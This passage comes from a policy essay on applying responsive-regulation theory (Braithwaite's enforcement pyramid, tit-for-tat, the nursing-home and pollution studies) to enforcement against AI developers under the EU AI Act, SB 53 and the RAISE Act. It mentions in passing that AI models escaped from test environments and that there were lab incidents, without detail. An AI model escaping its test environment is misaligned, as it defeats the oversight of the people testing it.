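Heavy punishment can also create what Braithwaite calls a subculture of resistance. Companies exploit loopholes, the government writes narrower rules to close them, and both sides lose sight of the underlying danger. AI law has produced disputes over scope from the start. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test environment, and Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*,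 reported that lawyers contest the Act's reach. A company may raise such a question in good faith, but if every incident becomes an argument about definitions, the regulator will learn less about what went wrong.

The postulate most relevant to AI is that regulators must rely heavily on persuasion where technology changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. AI is changing that quickly. For example, SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing power. The statute requires a state department to review such definitions every year.

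But fast change also makes persuasion harder. Officials have less settled knowledge to draw on, and a model can be replaced before negotiations over it end. Braithwaite's postulate is a good argument against detailed rules but a weaker one against sanctions. A legislature could impose a broad duty to control serious risks, let officials and developers discuss what that requires, and still give officials a way to act within days if the talks fail.

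### The benign big gun

Braithwaite and his colleagues used statistical methods to sort 96 Australian regulatory agencies by how they enforced the law. The agencies in one cluster had enormous powers but never or hardly ever used them. The Reserve Bank could take over banks and seize gold, the Broadcasting Tribunal could shut down stations, and oil and gas regulators could stop production on a rig at huge expense. These agencies rarely prosecuted anyone either. A lawyer for a consumer group called the Tribunal's approach "regulation by raised eyebrows".

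Braithwaite called these agencies "benign big guns" and suggested that their power might explain their gentleness. A company that knows a regulator can keep escalating has reason to settle early, so the regulator seldom has to escalate. He predicted that cooperation and compliance would be greatest where an agency played tit-for-tat, had a full range of responses, and could impose a very severe maximum penalty. Removing the severe penalties at the top of the pyramid would give companies less reason to respond to the mild measures at the bottom.

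The study did not test this hypothesis. Braithwaite offered it as speculation and acknowledged that the data could not measure how well the 96 agencies achieved their goals. There are other explanations for the pattern. Banking and broadcasting had a few large companies, so officials could simply telephone their executives. An agency that never uses its powers may also have been captured by the industry it regulates, which a count of its prosecutions would not show.

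Braithwaite later limited his own theory in *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* (2014). He considered research by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth and colleagues, who found that nonviolent resistance to governments succeeded twice as often as armed struggle. Nonviolent movements also did worse when they had a violent wing. If a harsher last resort always helped, the option of taking up arms should have made these movements stronger. Braithwaite concluded that the evidence refuted the benign big gun as a general theory of social action. The finding is a reason not to assume that a more frightening maximum sanction will always produce more cooperation, though it does not settle what an AI regulator should do, because recalling an AI model is not an act of violence.

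He also wondered how far a regulator could bluff. In September 2026, when a journalist asked the European Commission about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, citing AFP). Cornelißen noted that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in connection with specific incidents. How seriously a developer takes such a statement will depend partly on whether the AI Office has the staff to build a case that would survive in court. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, cites a recommendation that the office should have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

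### The European ladder

The AI Act gives the Commission a fairly complete set of responses. Before using most of its powers, the AI Office may start a "structured dialogue", a formal conversation with the developer about its testing and safeguards. The next step is a request for documents or information. The European Commission's *Article 91* requires each request to state its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, so the request also serves as a warning.

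If the answers are insufficient, or the office wants to investigate a risk at EU level, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the office to request access to the source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) goes further and permits as much access as the developer's employees have, including to the model's weights. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the evaluators did.

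*Article 93* then lets the European Commission tell a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It also contains the most useful middle step. If a developer offers during the dialogue to reduce a risk, the Commission can make the developer's commitments binding and take no further action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies can settle an investigation without a finding that they broke the rules. If the developer breaks its commitments, the Commission can reopen proceedings.

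Fines are available at every step. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the same maximum, 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, whether a developer breaks a safety duty, misleads officials, refuses access or ignores an ordered measure. The breach must be intentional or negligent, and the Commission must take account of commitments the developer has made.

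The Commission can skip several steps in an emergency. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a breach, it can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings for a fine. This partly answers the complaint that a pyramid of sanctions is too slow for dangerous technology.

The biggest gap is the lack of a small, quick penalty. The Commission could impose a modest fine, but it would first have to send preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a reply and give the developer access to the file. The Court of Justice could then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. These steps are reasonable in a case worth billions but far too much for a report that is two weeks late. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments, which grow until a company complies, but doesn't set a rate or specify when the Commission may use them. These provisions also contain no criminal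 penalties. Developers need no licence, so the closest equivalent to revoking one is withdrawing a model.

Officials may also hesitate to use the powers they have. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reported that President Trump had threatened "substantial" tariffs after the EU fined Google $1 billion under a different law. If a fine could start a trade dispute, a sanction intended as a middle step may in practice be close to the most severe.

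### The American ladders

SB 53's only real sanction is a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. California's attorney general can seek it in court if a large developer fails to publish a required document or report an incident, makes a misleading statement, or breaks its own safety framework. The statute has no warning stage and gives no one the power to order a fix or to suspend or recall a model. The Office of Emergency Services receives reports under the statute, but the statute doesn't empower it to demand more documents. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million before passing it.

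| Response | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Structured dialogue, with the option of binding commitments | No set procedure |
| Warning | Information request that states possible fines | None |
| Inspection | Model evaluation | None |
| Civil penalty | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Criminal penalty | None | None |
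| Suspension | Interim order or market restriction | None |
| Loss of the right to sell | Withdrawal or recall | None |

Penalties under New York's RAISE Act are slightly more graduated. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the state cut the maximum penalties to a tenth, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law also has a small daily penalty, which the EU lacks. According to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026), a developer that does not file its disclosures owes $1,000 a day, though this is too little for a large company to notice. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the state's Department of Financial Services will have broad powers to make and enforce rules when the amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

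Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a federal bill in September 2026 that would make daily penalties much larger. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act would also create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that the bill includes civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A daily penalty suits a company that is delaying compliance, because the pressure grows without a new decision each time and ends when the company complies.

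For now, the federal government has a voluntary review at the bottom of its ladder and little between that and stopping a release. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases on unspecified criteria. If so, the government has avoided the television regulator's problem, since developers know it will use its harshest power. But they cannot tell what conduct would avoid it, so the threat gives them little reason to behave better.

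ARI proposes fixed safety standards with penalties for breaking them, plus a short emergency order. The order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. To grant an extension, the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Officials could use such an order more readily than a recall because a mistake would set the developer back only by days, and a judge would soon review it.

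### Fines against the value of an early release

Three percent of annual turnover is about eleven days' revenue. A developer deciding whether to skip safety work would compare that amount with the value of releasing its model earlier.

Suppose a new model raises the company's revenue by a fraction g, and skipping the work lets the company release it d days earlier. The company gains g × d days' revenue. If p is the chance that it will receive the maximum fine, the expected fine is 10.95 × p days' revenue. The company should therefore expect to lose money by skipping the work if p is greater than g × d / 10.95. The table gives this threshold for some invented cases.

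| Days gained | New model adds 10% to revenue | New model adds 20% to revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 27% | 55% |
| 60 | 55% | Even a certain fine is too small |
| 90 | 82% | Even a certain fine is too small |

These calculations treat all the extra revenue as profit. If half of it went on running the model, the required chances would halve, and a fine that was certain to be imposed would outweigh a gain of 60 days even in the right-hand column. But an early release may win customers who stay for years. The fine also depends on turnover in the previous financial year. If revenue has since doubled, the maximum fine equals only five and a half days of current revenue.

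The EU's maximum fine is large enough to matter, but a developer in a close race could still rationally risk it. Christoph estimates that it would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, though measured in days of revenue it is the same for every company with a turnover above €500 million. Below that level, the €15 million alternative applies and is a larger share of revenue. For a developer with a turnover of €100 million, it equals 55 days' revenue.

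American penalties are much smaller. California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, which a company with annual revenue of $50 billion earns in about ten and a half minutes. The Schatz–Warner penalty, charged for one violation every day for a year, would total about $91 million. That is about 16 hours' revenue for the same company, but 67 days' revenue for one that earns $500 million a year. A flat sum that would seriously hurt a small developer can be a minor expense for a large one, which is a good reason to tie penalties to turnover.

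Delaying a new model's release may work better than a fine because it removes the time that the developer gained by cheating. It is also easier to defend than a recall, since nobody loses a service they already use. If a developer skipped a month of testing, the Commission could keep the model off the European market until the developer completed the tests, though the Commission would have to show that the delay was necessary. The developer could still sell the model elsewhere, so if Europe provided a fifth of its sales, the delay would cancel only about a fifth of the gain. Adding a fine would cancel more of the gain.

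### Objections to the pyramid

Regulators often lack the resources to escalate through a pyramid of sanctions. Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really Responsive Regulation*, studied enforcement at Britain's environment and agriculture department and interviewed its staff. Fisheries inspectors could check only a small share of boats and landings, and relied on crews to report their own catches, which many understated. Graded sanctions are of little use against breaches that nobody detects. AI regulators have far fewer companies to watch, but they also depend on what those companies report, so adding inspectors may do more good than adding another sanction.

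Baldwin and Black also doubt that all companies respond to regulatory pressure. Competition or industry culture may affect some companies more, in which case starting with persuasion wastes time. Some researchers would sort companies by type and be stricter from the start with those unlikely to listen. Baldwin and Black acknowledge that empirical researchers have questioned whether such types are distinct, which fits Braithwaite's view that every company has mixed motives. A regulator with only a handful of developers can study each one and has less need to categorize them.

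Baldwin and Black propose that regulators look beyond whether a company complied and also consider how the company thinks, the institutions around the regulator, how different tools interact, whether the regime is working, and how all of these change. They anticipate the objection that this demands too much of busy officials. Their approach is probably more realistic for AI than for fishing, provided that the AI Office can hire people who understand both the models and the companies.

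Baldwin and Black also report the objection that a constant threat of punishment makes "voluntary" compliance impossible. Braithwaite himself put the word in quotation marks, and his theory doesn't require companies to feel free of pressure. It does depend on officials keeping the threat in the background, because a developer that hears about recalls at every meeting will probably send its lawyers.

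The pyramid's popularity is not good evidence that it works. Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, suggests that practitioners liked it partly because it gave theoretical support to the professional autonomy they wanted. Gradual escalation has proved difficult in practice. Mascini also argues that scholars concentrated on the pyramid and neglected the political questions about capitalism that Ayres and Braithwaite had cared about. AI law could repeat this mistake. A ladder of sanctions sets out how officials should respond to a breach but not how much risk the public should accept, and under SB 53 each developer largely decides that for itself.

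A ladder made only of punishments also gives companies no reason to do more than the minimum. In *When to Punish, When to Persuade and When to Reward*, Kolieb proposes a "regulatory diamond" that combines enforcement of minimum standards with "aspirational regulation", which encourages companies to exceed them. In Scholz's model, rewarding cooperative companies makes cooperation easier to sustain.

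The EU already offers a modest reward. Companies that sign its code of practice, a voluntary guide to meeting their duties, can expect more trust from the Commission, while those that do not sign can expect more requests for information. Christoph names Meta as the most prominent company outside the code. Signing could become an easy way to avoid scrutiny, so a better reward would depend on what a developer had done. For example, officials could give faster answers and send fewer routine requests to a developer whose past reports had proved accurate when checked.

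## Choosing how to treat a developer at the start

A regulator usually has to choose how to treat a developer before it knows whether the developer means to comply. Tit-for-tat and Braithwaite's pyramid both start gently and rely on the regulator to get tougher if its trust proves misplaced. Whether that is sensible depends on how much harm a wrong first guess would do and how companies react to the way officials first treat them.

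### The cost of a wrong first guess

Scholz's pollution figures allow a rough comparison of the two possible mistakes. Suppose the agency values pollution prevented next year at 80 percent of pollution prevented this year. If it starts out lenient toward a firm that always evades, it prevents 50 tons in the first year instead of 75. It then sees its mistake and turns strict, so the mistake results in 25 extra tons of pollution.

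If the agency is strict toward a firm that was willing to comply, it prevents 25 tons more in the first year. But if the firm then stops complying and the two settle into a permanent legal battle, the agency prevents 25 tons less in every later year. That loss is worth 100 tons today, so the net loss is 75 tons. If p is the chance that the firm is willing to comply, leniency is the better opening when p × 75 is greater than (1 − p) × 25, or when p is above 25 percent.

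If the firm forgives quickly, retaliating for only one year against an agency that has turned lenient before complying again, the loss from the harsh opening is only 15 tons and p must be above 62.5 percent. If the loss from one year of misplaced trust were 500 tons instead of 25, and the harsh opening again led to a permanent battle, p would have to be above 87 percent.

An AI regulator can start by trusting a developer on some matters and verifying others. For example, it can take the developer's word that a late document is nearly finished, but still insist on checking how well the developer guards the weights of a dangerous model.

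These sums assume that a harsh opening spoils the relationship. The most detailed evidence on whether it does comes from Australian nursing homes.

### Inspecting 410 nursing homes

In the 1980s, Australian journalists reported on nursing homes where residents lay for hours in urine-soaked sheets or had bed sores the size of a fist. The federal government responded in 1987 with 31 standards covering health care, privacy, freedom of choice, safety and other parts of residents' lives. John Braithwaite, Toni Makkai and their colleagues studied the inspections that followed.

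They interviewed the directors of nursing who ran 410 homes around Sydney, Melbourne, Brisbane and Adelaide between May 1988 and March 1990. They had picked 242 of the homes at random, and 96 percent of those picked agreed to take part. The other 168 were homes in the same regions that inspectors happened to visit during the study.

Each inspection team had at least two members, including a nurse, and spent an average of 6.5 hours in the home. The team rated every standard as met, partly met or not met, and the researchers added up the ratings to get a compliance score from 0 to 31, which averaged 26. When the researchers sent their own experienced nurses to rate homes on the same day, the two sets of ratings agreed closely, with reliability between 0.93 and 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

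### Fear of penalties explained almost nothing

For *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, Braithwaite and Makkai (1991) asked each director how likely the government was to find out if the home kept failing six standards, how likely it was to impose each of five sanctions, and how much each sanction would hurt. The sanctions ranged from a $2,000 fine to the loss of the home's licence.

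The expected penalty from each sanction is the product of a director's three answers: the chance of detection, the chance that the sanction would follow, and its severity. Severity is measured on a scale where losing government funding for new residents equals 1. On average, directors put the chance of detection by the federal government at 76 percent and the chance that it would then cut off all funding at 42 percent. The median director thought losing all funding would be five times as bad as losing it for new residents. The expected penalty from losing all funding is therefore 0.76 × 0.42 × 5, or about 1.6. Adding the results for all five sanctions gives a director's total expected penalty.

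Directors who expected the heaviest penalties did not run the most compliant homes, which suggests that fear of penalties did not explain compliance. The total expected penalty had a correlation of −0.01 with the official compliance score and 0.02 with the directors' own ratings of their homes. Expected penalties predicted compliance no better among owners, profit-making homes, directors who had thought more about sanctions, or directors who had little belief in the law.

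Only one measure had any effect, and it was slight. Directors who thought state officials would detect persistent breaches ran somewhat more compliant homes, with a correlation of about 0.1, but the effect was no longer statistically significant once the researchers included every sanction in one model. In *Dialectics of Corporate Deterrence*, Makkai and Braithwaite (1994) tested the theory on data from repeated inspections and again found partial support for the idea that managers comply better when they expect to be caught.

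The result is striking because deterrence should work well in a nursing home. These homes had about 40 employees on average, and each had one manager who controlled nearly everything, so the manager's fear of punishment should have affected what the staff did. A large AI company has many more layers of management between an executive who fears a fine and the engineers who decide how thoroughly to test a model.

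But the study compared managers who all worked under the same sanctions. Most directors thought detection and punishment were likely, more likely than the researchers considered realistic, and some admitted they were guessing. Penalties could keep the whole industry compliant without explaining why one home did better than another. Evidence for deterrence is also stronger in American workplaces, where Wayne Gray and Scholz found in 1993 that penalties reduced accidents in the years after an inspection. The nursing-home result is a good argument against starting a relationship with threats, but it does not show that a regulator could do without the power to carry them out.

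### Trust, disapproval and a say in the result

Inspectors returned to 341 of the homes, mostly after 18 to 20 months, so the researchers could see how each home had changed. A home that was good at both visits gives little information about what the inspectors achieved, but a change between visits might be partly due to the first one.

In *Trust and Compliance*, Braithwaite (1994) used the data to ask whether trust creates goodwill or whether companies abuse it. Compliance improved after inspections in which managers felt the inspectors had treated them as trustworthy. However, inspectors were more distrustful of homes at risk of slipping into poor care and intervened more in them. Trust may have helped the homes that received it, but inspectors may also have been good at spotting which homes would improve anyway.

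Officials can trust a company without overlooking its faults. In Braithwaite's theory of reintegrative shaming, the authorities clearly disapprove of what someone did but treat the person with respect, and then forgive them. Stigmatising shaming condemns the person as well as the act, and leaves them with a label that good conduct can't remove.

Makkai and Braithwaite tested the theory in *Reintegrative Shaming and Compliance with Regulatory Standards* (1994) by sorting inspection teams according to their attitudes toward homes that broke the rules. Homes visited by teams that believed in reintegrative shaming improved significantly, while those visited by stigmatising teams got worse by about the same amount. Homes visited by tolerant and understanding teams fell between the two, so inspectors did better when they objected to a breach than when they excused it, provided they did not treat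 the home as a villain.

Reintegrative shaming worked better where the team and the home were interdependent, and had no effect where there was no link between them. This is encouraging for AI, since officials deal with the same few companies repeatedly, but less so where a regulator's only contact with a developer is by letter to its lawyers.

By measuring the inspectors' attitudes, the researchers avoided one weakness of the trust study, in which managers pleased with a good result might have remembered the inspectors more fondly. But nobody assigned teams to homes at random, so stigmatising teams could have differed from the others in skill or in the kinds of homes they visited. Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite (2007) acknowledge in *Regulating Aged Care*, a later book on the whole project, that they could not run randomised trials of regulatory interventions.

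Harris called the nursing-home study probably the strongest support for the theory up to that time (*Reintegrative Shaming, Shame, and Criminal Justice*, 2006). The other tests Harris reviewed had mixed results. In one survey, adults who had experienced more stigma expected to commit more offences, but those who had experienced more reintegrative shaming did not expect to commit fewer. Harris later surveyed 652 tax offenders, and the results fitted the theory better (*Shaming, Shame and Recidivism*, 2007).

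Harris's 2006 article also drew on an experiment that did use random assignment. Police in Canberra sent some drunk drivers to court and offered others a conference, which is a meeting about the harm an offence causes and how to repair it. Interviews with 720 of the drivers showed that they found the conferences more reintegrative than court, but not less stigmatising. Officials who try to be respectful may still leave people feeling humiliated.

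In *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance*, Makkai and Braithwaite (1996) studied fairness in nursing-home inspections. They asked directors whether inspectors were consistent, accurate, impartial and respectful of their rights, whether it was easy to get mistakes corrected, and whether directors had any control over the process. Only control was associated with improved compliance. They measured control by asking whether the inspection team had let directors give their views, had taken notice of what they said, and had let it influence the ratings. About 70 percent of directors agreed that teams took notice, and about half thought their comments had influenced the final ratings.

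The inspection procedure gave them that opportunity. After its first visit and before sending its final report, the team met the home's staff to discuss its provisional ratings and agree on a plan for correcting faults, and it sometimes returned to gather more evidence. The head of an American nursing-home association told the researchers that an owner who resented a fine as unfair would pay it by cutting spending on food and blame the officials. An AI company could similarly pay a fine by cutting its safety team's budget.

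### Evidence from other regulators

Scholz tested his theory in 1991, using injury rates from American states, some of which run their own workplace-safety programmes. Enforcement reduced injuries more where it was cooperative, but groups that benefited from the safety law tended to oppose cooperation. A comparison of states can't show how a particular firm reacted to a particular inspector. States with cooperative inspectors may also have had employers who were easier to work with.

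Parker and Nielsen (2011) studied how businesses saw the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), which enforces the country's competition and consumer law. Their findings supported responsive regulation, but the direction of cause is uncertain because the study relied on perceptions, and a business that already respects the law may be more inclined to see its regulator as reasonable. Only a minority of businesses regarded the ACCC as responsive, even though it was explicitly committed to responsive regulation. This may matter more to anyone designing a regime, because a regulator can believe it is adjusting its treatment to each company's conduct when most of those companies do not notice.

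### The compliance trap

Nursing-home staff may dislike inspectors, but few would defend leaving a resident in soiled sheets. In other industries, companies and regulators disagree about whether a breach is wrong at all. Parker (2006), in *The “Compliance” Trap*, examined what happened when the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) acted against cartels, in which competitors secretly fix prices or divide up customers. The article draws on 83 interviews with ACCC staff, business people and their lawyers, and concentrates on four cases that both sides considered successful.

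The ACCC had started with weak deterrence, because cartels earned more than the courts took from them. In one case, firms selling fire-protection equipment made estimated profits of more than 50 times their penalties. Yet many of the firms were small and could not have paid the legal maximum. Criminologists call this the deterrence trap, in which any fine large enough to deter a company would also ruin it and harm its innocent employees.

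So the ACCC relied on other kinds of pressure. It publicised cases, pursued individual managers, made firms set up compliance programmes, and described cartels as morally wrong. This partly worked. The freight company TNT settled for A$6 million in one afternoon, largely because the litigation was distracting its managers and the publicity was hurting its reputation. But TNT then said publicly that it accepted no guilt.

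Many business leaders thought the ACCC was treating honest people as criminals. The managing director of an electrical-transformer company, who had cooperated from the day the ACCC first contacted him, said he had joined a cartel to keep the business alive and save Australian jobs. The ACCC's chair, Allan Fels, told the press that the cartel had illegally gained tens of millions of dollars by pushing up prices, although the ACCC had given the court no evidence of inflated prices. Lawyers told Parker that such treatment had increased defiance among clients who were willing to comply.

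In what Parker calls the compliance trap, companies that see no moral weight in a rule regard tough enforcement as unfair and lobby politicians to restrain the regulator. If the regulator is lenient to avoid this backlash, it doesn't change their behavior. Business leaders complained about Fels to ministers, and the government reappointed him for less than four years instead of the usual five. It later chose a successor whom business found more acceptable.

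Parker chose cases because they looked like successes, so finding the trap there makes it more likely that less admired regulators fall into it too. But the interviews record what people believed about the ACCC's methods, often through lawyers whose clients had just lost money, and do not measure how many firms later broke the law. Attitudes to cartels had also changed a lot over the previous 20 years, and the ACCC's campaign may have contributed to that.

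### Agreement on the rule itself

Parker argues that regulators need political and public support for the rule, and that a better enforcement technique can't replace that support. Braithwaite had already said that responsive regulation requires a just law, because otherwise officials and companies will spend most of their time at the base of the pyramid arguing over whether the law is just. Parker thought every page about responsive regulation should include this qualification in capital letters.

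When a regulator gets tougher, it wants the company to conclude that it did something wrong and should stop. *Consequences of Tit-for-Tat Enforcement* (Gezelius, 2019) argues that the company will draw that conclusion only if it shares the regulator's idea of wrongdoing, and may otherwise see simple aggression. Gezelius therefore expects tit-for-tat to work best where law and local morality match: people support what the law requires, accept the authority of whoever made it, and agree with the law about when someone is to blame. He bases this hypothesis on earlier research, including ethnographic studies of how people comply, rather than on a new test.

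AI developers and the EU agree on some things, such as testing for dangerous capabilities. The large developers ran these tests before the AI Act required them, so an official who asks about them is appealing to a value the developers already hold. The two sides agree less about authority, as President Trump's tariff threats suggest. Blame may be the hardest thing to agree on. If a model misbehaves during a safety test, its developer may think the company acted responsibly by finding the problem, while officials think the developer ran the test negligently.

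A regulator that seeks agreement could also give too much away by weakening a rule until companies no longer object to it, which would be a form of capture. Parker regards some conflict as necessary, because companies have to confront the difference between how they see themselves and what they did. Agreement also does not always have to come before enforcement. Australian executives came to accept competition law partly while the ACCC was enforcing it against them. An AI regulator may not have 20 years for the same process, so it has a strong reason to argue about what a rule means before the first serious breach.

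### The AI Office's first year

The AI Office began gently, though it had little choice while it lacked enforcement powers. It used the year from August 2025 to work with companies on the code of practice. The European Commission said it would treat signatories that had not yet met all their commitments as acting in good faith, and would help them comply fully. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who has dealt with the office on behalf of AI companies, described its approach as "very cooperative".

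This policy followed the nursing-home researchers' advice to start with trust and dialogue, but neither side could learn much about the other from it. A developer lost little by being pleasant to an office that couldn't punish it, and the office's patience didn't show how it would use its powers once it had them. In Kydd's model of reassurance, stakes this small don't separate trustworthy players from untrustworthy ones. Signing the code was weak evidence of good intentions while breaking a commitment had no legal consequence. Refusing to sign didn't prove bad intentions either, since companies may meet the same duties in another way.

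The office changed its approach quickly once it could enforce the law. Three weeks later, on 24 August 2026, it sent formal requests to providers of general-purpose models, separate from its inquiries into that summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Mätzler found the requests more demanding than their heading, "Simple request for information", suggested. The office expected companies to have worked out whether the law's definitions covered their models, drafted their documentation, appointed a European representative, and either signed the code or found another way to meet the duties in its three chapters. Companies whose models pose systemic risk, the category with the strictest duties, had to answer extra questions.

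Sending similar questions to many companies was a sensible opening because no company could take the letter as an accusation. It also gave the office a baseline for comparing their answers. The office opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on the models, which should make developers more likely to expect that someone will notice a false answer. That expectation was the only part of deterrence for which the nursing home evidence showed any support.

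The requests could still have seemed abrupt after a friendly year. Lawyers who dealt with the ACCC complained that it sent compulsory requests without calling first, which made their clients feel like criminals. A European company that had been told to expect good faith might react the same way unless officials had explained beforehand what would change in August. The nursing-home studies are evidence for a regulator being warm and demanding at the same time, but not for being warm for a year and demanding afterward.

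### A first meeting, a first request and a first fault

Officials should use the first meeting to find out where the developer disagrees with them. They could describe a few realistic cases, such as a model that escapes from a test or a safety evaluation that finishes a week after release, and ask the company which it would consider a breach. Valerie Braithwaite, who co-wrote *Regulating Aged Care*, distinguishes five postures that companies take toward a regulator: commitment, capitulation, resistance, game-playing and disengagement. A developer that openly resists a rule may be easier to work with than one that praises it and then looks for loopholes, so officials shouldn't treat an objection as evidence of bad faith. They should write down the points still in dispute and say which interpretation they will apply in the meantime.

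The developer's engineers should attend as well as its lawyers. Officials can mention their sanctions once, plainly, and then return to discussing safety.

A regulator should telephone the company before sending its first formal request, unless there is a real danger that the company would destroy evidence. It should ask comparable companies the same questions, including at least one whose answer officials can check for themselves. For example, officials could ask for the results of a safety test and repeat part of it. If the results match, they have a reason to trust the company that doesn't depend on how polite it is. If they don't match, the company should have a chance to explain before anyone draws a conclusion, because two competent teams can get different results from the same model.

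The developer will probably learn more from the regulator's reaction to the first fault than from anything the regulator said earlier. If a company leaves a serious weakness out of its safety report, officials should say that the omission was wrong and why it matters, since inspectors who disapproved openly achieved more than tolerant ones. They should then hear the company's account and agree on a correction with a date. If the weakness could cause severe harm in the meantime, they should restrict the model before having this conversation.

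Parker would also have officials insist that the company admit responsibility, so that it cannot settle and then deny everything, as TNT did. But an AI developer's confession in Brussels could become evidence in an American court, so a regulator that demands one may get silence. A written statement of facts that both sides accept is a reasonable compromise. Anything the regulator publishes should keep to those facts and leave out guesses about motive, which did much to offend the transformer company. Once officials have checked the company's corrected report, they should announce the correction as publicly as they announced the fault.

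## Deciding when to escalate and how far

Even a regulator that begins well will eventually find a fault that talking does not fix, and must then decide whether to get tougher and by how much. Economists have studied this decision most closely in the regulation of factories that pollute air and water, because environmental agencies keep detailed records of inspections, violations and fines.

### Why firms comply when fines are rare

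*Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) examines 217 large American pulp and paper mills. Between 1988 and 1996, the mills exceeded their limits for two common water pollutants 423 times. Regulators fined them 24 times, and the average fine was $48,000. That works out to about $2,700 per violation, a small sum for a paper mill. Yet in an average month, only about 2 percent of the mills were in violation.

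Gray and Shadbegian (2005) describe firms' compliance under weak penalties as a puzzle of "excessive" compliance, which some researchers explain by social norms and company culture. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington showed that a firm might comply under such penalties even if it cared only about money.

In Harrington's model, the regulator sorts firms into two groups by their records. Firms in the lenient group face few inspections and small fines. If an inspector catches one breaking the rules, it moves to the strict group, where inspections are frequent and fines are larger. A firm in the strict group that passes an inspection has a chance of moving back. The fine for a first violation can be small because the firm mainly worries about being moved to the strict group.

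Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, put numbers on the model:

| | Lenient group | Strict group |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance of inspection each round** | 20% | 50% |
| **Fine if caught** | 50 | 300 |
| **Average fine for violating** | 10 | 150 |

Suppose complying costs a firm 200 per round and it values the next round 0.9 times as much as the current one. The average fine is below 200 in both groups, so a firm that considered only the current round would always violate.

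A firm that always violates can expect to pay 1,500 in total if it is in the strict group and 1,000 if it is in the lenient group, so leaving the strict group saves it 500. If 90 percent of firms that pass an inspection move back to the lenient group, complying gives the firm a 45 percent chance of moving before the next round. With a discount factor of 0.9 per round, that chance is worth 0.9 × 0.45 × 500, or about 202. Complying also avoids an average fine of 150. A firm in the strict group therefore saves money by complying as long as compliance costs less than about 352, which is more than twice the average fine.

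The drawback is that this firm has no reason to comply while it is in the lenient group. It violates until an inspector catches it, complies until it leaves the strict group, and then violates again. In the long run it complies 31 percent of the time. Even so, the regulator does better than if it always treated everyone strictly. It would then have to inspect in half of all rounds, and the firm would never comply because 150 is less than 200. With two groups, the regulator inspects the firm in only 29 percent of rounds.

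Cason and Gangadharan tested the model on 114 students playing for money. Students in the strict group broke the rules 37 percent of the time when passing an inspection usually returned them to the lenient group, and 49 percent of the time when it rarely did. They responded to the incentive, but much less than the model predicted (0 and 100 percent). Heightened scrutiny seems to deter a firm less if the firm has little hope of leaving it.

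The theory also has a weakness outside the laboratory because Harrington assumed that all firms were identical and that the regulator knew their costs. Raymond (1999) showed in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* that the results may not hold without those assumptions.

### What would happen without escalation

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs a version of this system under the Clean Air Act. It classes plants that break the rules as regular violators, and the worst as "high priority violators". *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimates how much the system achieves.

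A Texas oil refinery had a record of minor violations. In 2011 someone there closed a valve that should have stayed open, causing a benzene leak. Because the leak came from an unauthorised source, the refinery was classed as a high priority violator. When it had another minor release the next year, its fine was double what it would otherwise have been. The refinery left the category in 2013, after investing twice in pollution control.

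The EPA published its criteria for placing a plant in the category. Some violations qualified automatically, such as failing to obtain certain major permits. Others required officials' judgement, such as a "substantial" failure to test, monitor or report. Any violation by a "chronic or recalcitrant violator" also qualified, so a plant could enter the category through a series of smaller breaches.

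Treatment differed greatly between the categories. The table gives averages per plant for each quarter from 2007 to 2013, and the average fine includes plants that paid nothing.

| | In compliance | Regular violator | High priority violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chance of inspection** | 8.5% | 23.4% | 39.6% |
| **Chance of a fine** | 0.15% | 2.75% | 11.9% |
| **Average fine** | $40 | $610 | $8,050 |

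To estimate what this achieved, Blundell and colleagues modelled the choices of more than 100,000 plants. Each quarter, a plant in violation either invests in pollution control or waits. Investing costs money now but makes a return to compliance more likely, while waiting risks more inspections and fines. The researchers looked for the dollar values that best explained when plants had invested. In the simplest version of the model, the burden of an investment was equivalent to $480,000 in fines, and that of a quarter as a high priority violator was equivalent to $10,900, on top of any fines the plant paid.

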